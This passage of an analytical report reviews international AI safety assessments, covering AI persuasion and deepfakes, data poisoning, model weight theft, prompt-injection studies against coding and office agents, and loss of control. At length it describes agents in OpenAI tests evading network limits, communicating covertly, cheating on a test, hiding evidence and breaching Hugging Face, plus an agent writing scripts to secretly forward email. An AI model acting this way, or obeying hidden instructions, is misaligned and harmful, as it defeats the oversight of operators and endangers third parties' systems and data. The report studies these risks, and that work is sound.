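People may also resist a chatbot they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined being contacted by a campaigner or a chatbot. They penalised campaigns both for using AI and for trying to change their minds.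 Campaigns could avoid the first penalty by hiding their use of a chatbot, which is one reason to expect that some will.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour as well as attitudes, including whether people signed real petitions, and found sizeable effects. This newer evidence counts against a common objection, made by Felix Simon of Oxford University in heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, that a changed opinion needn't lead to a changed vote. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, but it is a better test than rating an opinion on a screen.

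In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found many attempts to use AI to influence people outside experiments, but little sign that they had succeeded. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little evidence that people had widely shared the content. Only about 1% of posts flagged as misleading by social media users or platforms were classified as AI-generated, though this figure excludes AI-written posts that nobody recognised as such.

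### Deepfakes and the Romanian election

Blaming AI for an election result requires showing that AI made or spread the material, that enough voters saw it, that it changed their votes, and that a cheaper method wouldn't have done the same. The UN Panel's examples establish only part of this.

Its largest figure is a count of 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or planned them for 2024. That is only about two per country in a year, although the researchers surely missed some deepfakes. The count doesn't show how many people saw or believed the deepfakes, and a fake of a politician isn't necessarily about an election.

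In one of the Panel's cases, automated calls used the cloned voice of a sitting head of state to tell people not to vote in a primary. The details match the calls that imitated President Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. In this case, AI clearly made the recording, and someone clearly meant to keep people from voting. But a good impressionist could have recorded the same message, so AI mainly made the deception cheaper and easier.

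Romania is a much weaker example of harm from AI-generated content, even though the consequences there were greater. The Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election in December 2024, after the first round. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a platform reportedly showed test accounts content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputed this, and the annulment remains in legal dispute. If the finding is right, the AI involved was a recommendation algorithm, a much older technology than chatbots. The annulment is evidence that a court took digital interference very seriously, but it doesn't show that a deepfake or a general-purpose model won anyone's vote.

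The Panel acknowledges that experts disagree about these cases, but elsewhere in its report it states without qualification that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, which its examples don't establish.

Both main assessments were published before the US midterm elections of November 2026, so neither covers them. Campaigns appear to have begun using AI by then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a July NPR report on AI in political text messages and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election from the website of a company called Convos. Such sources can show that campaigns use AI, but they are poor evidence of how many votes it changes.

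### Whether AI erodes a shared reality

The UN Panel worries more broadly that people will lose the common understanding of facts that a democracy needs. It describes three ways this could happen. *Epistemic erosion* is a gradual loss of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. *Synthetic consensus* is AI-generated content that makes an opinion look far more popular than it is. The *liar's dividend* is what a dishonest person gains from the mere existence of deepfakes. For example, a minister recorded taking a bribe can say that the recording is fake.

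Sceptics think the danger to elections is exaggerated. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political beliefs are hard to change and that people ignore messages from sources they dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, which he wrote with the psychologist Sacha Altay, concludes that the worst predictions about recent elections did not come true.

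This disagreement is only partly about evidence, because small effects on votes don't refute a claim about trust. Deepfakes could change no election results and still make people doubt genuine recordings. Simon is more worried about a slow loss of trust, though he expects it to come mainly from careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media.

The sceptics have the better evidence on past elections. The Panel may still be right about trust, but it gives no figures for how often the liar's dividend works or whether people now reject more true information than they used to. Repeated surveys could test this by showing people genuine recordings and asking whether they believe them. Until then, overstating the problem carries some risk, because politicians can more easily deny a real recording when the public thinks deepfakes are everywhere.

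## AI systems as targets of attack

A company that connects an AI agent to its email gives outsiders a new way to attack its systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that attackers can target an AI system at every stage of its life, from its training data to the material it reads once in use. The Safety Report presents much of its evidence on these attacks in its chapter on technical safeguards.

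### Tampering with training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from websites that anyone can create or edit. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it. The resulting model may behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input, then do what the attacker wanted. For example, a poisoned coding model might write sound programs for everyone except the staff of one bank, whose name triggers the bad behaviour. Tests before release would probably miss this, because the testers don't know which word to try.

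In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough to plant unwanted behaviour in a model, and that some research found this regardless of the model's size. Larger models usually learn from more text, which might be expected to weaken the effect of a fixed number of malicious documents. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025% of the total.

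But "unwanted behaviour" could mean anything from printing nonsense to leaking passwords, and the figure doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to cause the worst of these. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is expensive and error-prone. Poisoned documents may be even harder to filter out because they can look harmless.

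Some companies try to control where their data comes from. GE Vernova, which makes power-generation equipment, requires suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. Such a catalogue is practical for a firm that trains a small model on its own maintenance records, but much less so for a developer that trains on a large part of the public web. If an open-weight model is trained on poisoned data, everyone who builds a product on it inherits the flaw.

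### Theft of a model's parameters

A frontier model's parameters are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations only because it controlled who could use the parameters. A developer's filters, monitoring and ability to withdraw a faulty model also depend on that control.

A stolen copy would have none of these safeguards, and the thief could retrain it, like an open-weight model, to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer could not recall the copy or make the thief install a fix. The thief could also study the copy to find attacks that work on the developer's other products. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models in this way to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

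Theft therefore has many of the same effects as voluntary release, but a developer that plans a release can prepare for it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A thief might take a model that its developer had withheld because it was too dangerous. Honest researchers would get none of the benefits of an open release, and the public might not know about the theft.

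Running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so a stolen copy is more useful to a government or a well-funded criminal group than to someone with a laptop. This limits the risk only partly, because the thief could sell or publish the copy.

There is little public evidence about how well developers protect their model weights. *Unmitigated?* records that Meta told investors, in its annual report for 2025, that its work on AI exposes it to the compromise of source code and model weights. But companies list many risks in such reports, partly for legal reasons, so the disclosure shows only that Meta takes the possibility seriously.

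The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of closed models as "maximum but currently insufficient". That judgement is about misuse in general, and the Panel doesn't rate any company's defences against theft. It also found that government experts mostly see the safety test results that developers choose to share, so assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Outsiders probably know even less about defences against theft, because describing them in detail would help thieves.

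The assessments have an important gap on model theft. Developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the risk thresholds they set, but these restrictions do little good if someone can steal the model. Governments that rely on the restrictions also rely on security that they mostly can't inspect.

### Hidden instructions

An attacker can misuse a model without changing or stealing it. An agent receives its user's request and the material it works on, such as emails or web pages, in much the same form, and it can mistake text in that material for an instruction. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, and the user may never see them.

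The damage depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot that summarises a malicious web page might give a misleading summary. A coding agent can run commands on a programmer's computer, so it might delete files or send out passwords.

The UN Panel's main figure on these attacks is that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested two popular AI coding programs, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers hid instructions in *rule files*, which programmers often download to tell an agent how to write code in a particular style. They then asked the agent to tidy up a project and checked whether it also ran the attacker's commands. They used 314 attacks and ran each test once.

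The 84% is the highest result from five projects on which Cursor chose its own model, and the lowest was 66.9%. The researchers also compared different programs and models on one of these projects, and the success rate fell to 41.1% for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's commands 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the software around a model also affects its security.

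The test's design made success more likely. The researchers let the agents run commands without asking permission, which they say many programmers do for convenience. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran only part of the intended command. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks ran in full. If the same share applied to the highest success rate, about 75% of attempts would have worked completely.

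In Cursor, commands that only explored the computer worked 91% of the time on average, while more harmful commands that sent data to an outsider worked 56% of the time. The lower figure is probably more relevant to an organisation worried about stolen files, although it comes from only nine attacks on each project.

The Panel gives documentation and code repositories as examples of where attackers hide instructions, but Liu and colleagues tested only rule files. An agent is supposed to obey a rule file, so it may be less likely to follow an instruction in an ordinary document. The study therefore doesn't show that 84% of attacks hidden in documentation would succeed.

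However, the attacks were simple, and a skilled attacker might do better. For 20 of the attacks, some changes to the wording cut the number of successes from 15 to one or none, while others raised it to 17 or 19. Stopping agents from running commands directly would not solve the problem. In a further test, Liu and colleagues told the agent to put the commands into the program it was writing, and it did so in 277 of 314 cases. The programmer might then run them without noticing.

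### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition organised with AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and about 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

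Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, and attacks on it succeeded 41.1% of the time in Copilot but 8.5% in the competition. That difference must be due largely to what the researchers tested and how they counted, so the fall from 84% to 8.5% does not measure progress.

| | Coding editors (2025) | Public competition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 314 prepared in advance | About 272,000 attempts, including people's early failures |
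| Agents | Coding | Coding, office and other tools, and control of a computer screen |
| Success | The agent ran at least part of a harmful command | In most scenarios, the agent did the harmful act and hid it from the user |
| Success rate | 41.1% to 84.1% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because attackers can easily send hidden instructions to many people. If an attacker emailed 10,000 people whose assistants failed 0.5% of the time, about 50 attacks would succeed. The real number would probably be lower, since the participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn with the agent, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

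In the Safety Report's November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance. A developer could therefore accurately report a success rate of 7% per attempt even though an attacker who made ten attempts would get through about half the time.

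Models seem to be getting harder to hijack. The attack success rates reported by developers fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though Bengio and colleagues still called them relatively high. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. They also found attack methods that worked across several model families, which suggests a weakness in how models follow instructions rather than a mistake by one company. The competition covered models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generations, so it didn't test how well models released in late 2026 resist these attacks.

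### How security flaws and alignment failures compound

The UN Panel states that alignment failures and security vulnerabilities "interact and compound", but gives no example. Suppose an office manager has an AI assistant that can read her email, open the company's files and send messages, and an email from a supplier contains a hidden instruction to send a draft contract to an outside address.

If the assistant obeys the attacker's instruction but then lists everything it did, the manager can see the strange address and warn her colleagues. Obeying the instruction is a security flaw, but the list gives her a good chance of limiting the damage. The assistant might also tend to leave bad news out of its reports, perhaps because its training rewarded reports that people liked. This alignment failure might hide a missed appointment on an ordinary day, but after an attack it would keep the manager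 from learning that the contract was stolen.

If 20 such attacks succeed in a year, the manager misses two of them with honest reports and 18 with misleading ones. The misleading reports make the number of unnoticed leaks nine times as large, although they don't cause any leaks themselves.

The competition included a similar case. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email told it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the assistant did this and gave the user a summary that looked normal. The case shows that a hijacked agent can hide what it has done. But because the attacker asked for the concealment, it doesn't show that a model's own tendency to mislead people makes hijacking worse. The Panel's claim is plausible, but it needs evidence of that effect.

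Hijacking could count as an alignment failure, since an assistant that obeys a stranger instead of its user is not doing what the user wants. Distinguishing the two still helps when choosing a remedy, because training a model to report honestly won't necessarily teach it to ignore hidden instructions.

Some precautions help with both problems. If the assistant needs the manager's approval to send files to a new address, an attack is less likely to succeed, and its success depends less on what the assistant tells her. She has to check each request properly, though, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people often trust AI systems more than they should. Reading a full record of the assistant's actions is safer in principle, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for most users to check.

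### Unequal exposure of countries and languages

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists reliance on foreign software among the reasons the global South is more exposed to AI risks. A health ministry that uses a foreign company's assistant may be unable to inspect the model, test it properly or fix a flaw. If the company is slow to act, the ministry has to wait or stop using the assistant.

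The Panel's evidence for this finding is weaker than its reasoning. Judging by their titles, the three works it cites are about environmental damage and labour, water use, and critical minerals. For a similar statement about misuse, it cites a dataset of stereotypes. None of these sources appears to measure whether attacks on AI systems succeed more often in poorer countries.

Foreign software isn't necessarily less secure than local software either. The most resistant model in the competition was a closed American one, and a small local company may have fewer people to look for flaws. An open-weight model lets a country keep sensitive data at home and prevents a foreign supplier from cutting off access, but the country has to install fixes and watch for attacks itself. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's efforts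 to spread AI could deepen dependence on foreign suppliers because they emphasize private investment and cross-border data flows. The danger is greatest where a government adopts AI faster than it trains people to test and secure it.

The evidence on language is better. Both bodies report that models behave less safely in languages with little training data, many of them spoken mainly in the global South. The Panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building also found large gaps in performance, according to UNIN, the UN's innovation network. Passing safety tests in English may therefore give a false sense of security about a model's behavior in other languages.

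The weakness affects more than the people who speak these languages, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the language in which its safeguards are weakest. Developers therefore have a reason to fix it even if they have few customers where these languages are spoken. However, these findings are mostly about what users ask models to do. Whether hidden instructions also work better in these languages is a separate question.

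The November brief says countries can use test sets written with native speakers to check how a model performs in their own languages and circumstances. A country can do this without building a frontier model, and the results would help it decide whether an assistant is safe enough to connect to a hospital's email.

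## Loss of control

*Loss of control* is the risk that an AI system will act against people's wishes when nobody can correct it. It differs from the hijacking of an AI assistant, where a person, the attacker, still decides what the assistant does. The Safety Report and the UN Panel both treat the risk as serious but define it differently. The difference between their definitions began to matter in the summer of 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

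### Two definitions

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as those in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In their chapter on the subject, they write instead that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The chapter covers only *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight.

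In its September 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the EU's code of practice for developers similarly defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

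The Safety Report's definition describes an outcome that could be permanent, whereas the Panel's describes an ability that people might lose and regain within days.

Other definitions cover different cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the "no clear path" wording but includes cases in which people passively hand control to AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control by whether the operator can still "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Under that definition, an agent that stops on command might still count as a loss of control if it has already published private files, because the operator cannot undo the disclosure.

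*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control in research on AI or in other safety-critical industries. California's Senate Bill 53 nevertheless includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should report, so a company's legal duties could depend on what the term means.

### An agent that runs for weeks before someone stops it

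Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud-computing bill and never to open new accounts. The agent opens new accounts anyway and runs jobs on them for three weeks, until an engineer notices and stops the agent.

If the first stop command works, this is not loss of control under the Safety Report's definition. The company could have regained control at any time and failed to do so only because nobody was looking.

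The Panel's definition is harder to apply. If people lose control only when they can neither direct, constrain nor stop an agent, the company never lost control, because it could stop the agent. If losing any one of these abilities is enough, the company did lose control, because its instructions didn't constrain the agent. The word "reliably" is also hard to apply, since one successful stop doesn't show that the next would work. The reliability needed also depends on the stakes, so a stop command that works nine times in ten may be good enough to limit a cloud bill but not to protect a power grid.

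Changing how the three weeks end changes the verdicts:

| How it ends | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| The first stop command works | Not loss of control | Depends on the reading |
| Several stop commands fail, then an engineer unplugs one machine | Probably not, since the remedy was cheap | Loss of control until then |
| The company has to shut down a data centre that hospitals rely on | Depends on the wording | Loss of control until then |
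| Copies of the agent keep running on computers that nobody can find | Loss of control | Loss of control |

The data centre case fits only one of the Safety Report's two wordings. Regaining control is extremely costly, but there is a clear path to it because the engineers know exactly what to do. The reverse would be true if engineers spent weeks with no idea how to stop an agent and then discovered that a single command would do it at little cost.

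*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the stricter wording in the Safety Report's chapter because it limits the term to catastrophic risks, which need a different and more urgent response. But by the time anyone can confirm a case under this wording, it may be too late to do much about it. The Panel's definition lets governments learn from smaller failures, but it uses the same term for a runaway cloud bill and the end of human civilisation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* avoids much of this confusion by treating loss of control as a matter of degree.

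### The breach of Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about a real case that resembles the runaway cloud agent. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their network access, communicated when they were supposed to work separately, and cheated on a test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

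OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most about 6% of them took part in this exchange. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

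OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI's security team connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

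It isn't clear that people stopped most of the attack. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Under the Safety Report's definition, the incident was probably not loss of control. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began ending the test runs, and it later quarantined the parameters of the model mainly responsible. Under the Panel's definition, there is a good case that OpenAI lost control for a time, because neither its instructions nor its technical barriers constrained the agents. But the case is weaker if loss of control also requires that people be unable to stop the agents, because for most of that time nobody in charge knew that they needed to be stopped.

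The Panel calls the incident one of the "clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, but does not say that they did. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that more capable models could allow "real loss of control". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a senior adviser to the Safety Report, went further in November, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

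### The three conditions

Bengio said in September that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control. The Safety Report uses nearly the same three. As an argument, they run as follows:

1. Some AI agents pursue goals that conflict with what their developers or users intend.
2. Some of these agents are capable enough to pursue those goals despite people's efforts to prevent it.
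3. People put such agents in environments where they have, or can gain, the access they need.
4. Therefore people could lose control of an AI agent.

The conclusion contains the word "could" because each condition is a matter of degree. An agent may be capable enough to break into a company's servers but not nearly capable enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

### A misaligned goal

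An AI system is *misaligned* when it tends to act in ways that conflict with people's intentions. A chatbot that gets a date wrong because it lacks knowledge is making an ordinary mistake, and it should improve as it becomes more capable. But according to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, better planning can make a misaligned system worse, because the system pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

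Training can produce misalignment in at least two ways. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent went to the old location instead.

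The Hugging Face agents are stronger evidence, because nobody had designed the situation to bring out misbehaviour. The brief says they pursued a goal their developers hadn't assigned, which was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents ran experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others.

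In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents that four large developers were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents are good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one company, but without the total number of tasks, they don't show how common it is.

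There are also reasons for doubt. The test asked the agents to break into software, so attacking the wrong target was closer to their assignment than it would have been for an agent booking flights. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Some agents refused to join the attack and wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical. The misaligned behaviour therefore depended partly on circumstances and was not a fixed aim of every copy of the model.

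Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. This is a fair complaint about headlines, but the argument about loss of control doesn't depend on agents having desires, because an agent that takes over a company's servers causes the same problem with or without them. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by what a system observably does, and make no assumption about consciousness.

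### The capability to pursue it

The best-known measure of what agents can do by themselves is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a 50% success rate. METR estimates it much as AISI does for cyber tasks, but with a wider range of tasks, mostly in software. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks, from ones that take a person a second to ones that experts could work on for eight hours. This let METR put very weak and very strong models on one scale.

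The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Bengio and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months. At that pace, the time horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. That month, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The model may finish such a task much faster, so the figure doesn't measure how long it can work unsupervised. The horizon also falls sharply if the model has to be more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder. The shorter figure is close to the half hour that Bengio and colleagues gave for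 tasks that agents could complete reliably.

The estimates are also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, so METR could not easily set an upper limit.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. For example, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below 27 hours.

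This objection matters a great deal for forecasts of how soon AI will replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about loss of control because many agents can attempt the same plan. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each. One agent has about a 3% chance of completing the plan, but if 100 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure, but agents that share what they learn could raise it. Wijk and colleagues found that the Hugging Face agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

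An agent would need much more than the ability to complete long tasks to cause loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. It would have to evade oversight, deceive people, and keep running while they tried to shut it down. When Bengio and colleagues wrote the report, models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud-computing companies' identity checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still described the evidence as covering separate components of the capability, not systems that could cause full loss of control. These abilities are also difficult to test for, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

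### An environment that allows it

Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an environment that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages a cloud-computing service has many more opportunities to cause a disaster than one that answers customers' questions about deliveries.

The breach is strong evidence for this condition. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without the full safeguards it uses for customers. When it later recreated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it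 been running at the time.

These findings also support the main objection, that people choose the environment and can choose a better one. OpenAI has since required monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

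One careful company can't make every environment safe. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards or to give agents more access. An agent can also change its own environment, as the Hugging Face agents did when they gained access nobody had given them.

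### From February to September

The first Safety Report, published by the UK government in January 2025, called loss of control scenarios hypothetical and said they would require capabilities well beyond those of existing systems. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", although the systems were improving. Their evidence, which dated from before December 2025, showed early forms of the relevant behaviour in laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

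The UN Panel was more worried in its preliminary report in July. It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", the broadcaster Rudaw reported, and said that evidence of violations was accumulating. The report did not cover the breach, which became public later that month. In September, Bengio said that all three conditions had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

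The two judgements are about different things, so the later one doesn't reverse the earlier one. The February judgement was about whether AI systems could escape control in a way that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The breach didn't show that they could, because OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control of their systems. The Panel used a lower threshold, which makes it easier to say that the conditions for loss of control were present.

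The models had also changed, and some of the reasons for the February judgement are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The Hugging Face agents worked around obstacles for days, divided up the work, and took over real servers. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that current systems couldn't combine the relevant abilities over long periods in real environments. By July that was no longer safe to assume, even though the abilities the agents combined still fell far short of what a catastrophe would require.

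Bengio led both assessments, so the change was not a matter of one group of experts overruling another.

### Poor security or bad training

The Panel's brief gives two interpretations of the breach. The default one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

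Plenty of evidence supports the security interpretation. The brief found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. One OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. The security company Recorded Future takes this view in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, which says that inflated claims about such events can obscure how AI is really changing the threats that defenders face.

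Weak security probably allowed the breach, but it doesn't explain why the agents attempted it. OpenAI found that more elaborate kinds of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during such a run. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined the attack.

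*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues that the agents' behaviour in early July suggests their coordination was hard to remove. OpenAI cleared away their means of communication, and the agents rebuilt it within days. But OpenAI says it cleared the messages as a side effect of other repairs, and that the people in charge didn't know the agents were communicating. The rebuilding therefore shows that the behaviour was persistent, but not that it could survive a deliberate attempt to stop it.

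The interpretations are compatible but call for different remedies. Better barriers and monitoring would solve the problem if the agents' behaviour was only a security issue, but if training produces agents that look for ways around barriers, those barriers have to hold every time. For example, if one test run in ten would lead to an attempted break-in, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 attempts in 20,000 runs.

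A later disclosure from OpenAI makes the training problem look harder, because training against one security problem may have caused another. In the autumn, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions.

Nearly all the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which is an important weakness. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly longer official period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily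 on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, and let the company remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and said that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### What the brief declines to claim

The Panel does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood or timing. But it refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Regaining control of one group of agents is weak evidence that people could control future agents that might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

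The Panel's press release on the brief uses stronger language, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The breach alone doesn't establish that. The agents defeated some of OpenAI's barriers, but others, including its monitoring of the agents' reasoning, weren't switched on. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and might be the last. That was a personal opinion, and the Panel makes no such forecast.

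Experts disagreed about severe loss of control long before the breach. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The breach weakens the argument about monitoring, because monitoring helps only if companies use it and act on the results. It provides less evidence about whether AI systems could ever permanently escape human control.

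The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, including through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but it makes no recommendations. It notes that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. METR could count 44 incidents across four developers only because the companies gave it unpublished information.

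## How test results become official findings

A test scores one model under particular conditions, while an international assessment has to describe the state of AI in a few sentences. Developers, testers and writers each restate the result before it appears in the assessment, and each has to leave something out.

### From a test to an executive summary

The Safety Report's finding about novices and biological weapons is based on decisions that three developers made in 2025, including Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.

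Developers use written questions and harmless substitute tasks, which leave out much of what could go wrong for a real attacker. The design of a test also affects the score. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic acknowledges that results can change with the format of the questions and even the arrangement of the answer options.

Anthropic then compared its results with its own threshold. It added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that further tests would show Claude Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. Someone who knows only that Anthropic added safeguards can't tell which tests were inconclusive or how close the model came to the threshold.

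Bengio and colleagues discuss this decision alongside similar ones by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their chapter on biological risks describes the three cases separately, but their list of key developments combines them into one statement that the companies couldn't rule out that the models would "meaningfully help novices" develop weapons. The wording in the executive summary is that the models "could assist novices". Without the word "meaningfully", the finding means much less, because a search engine can also assist a novice.

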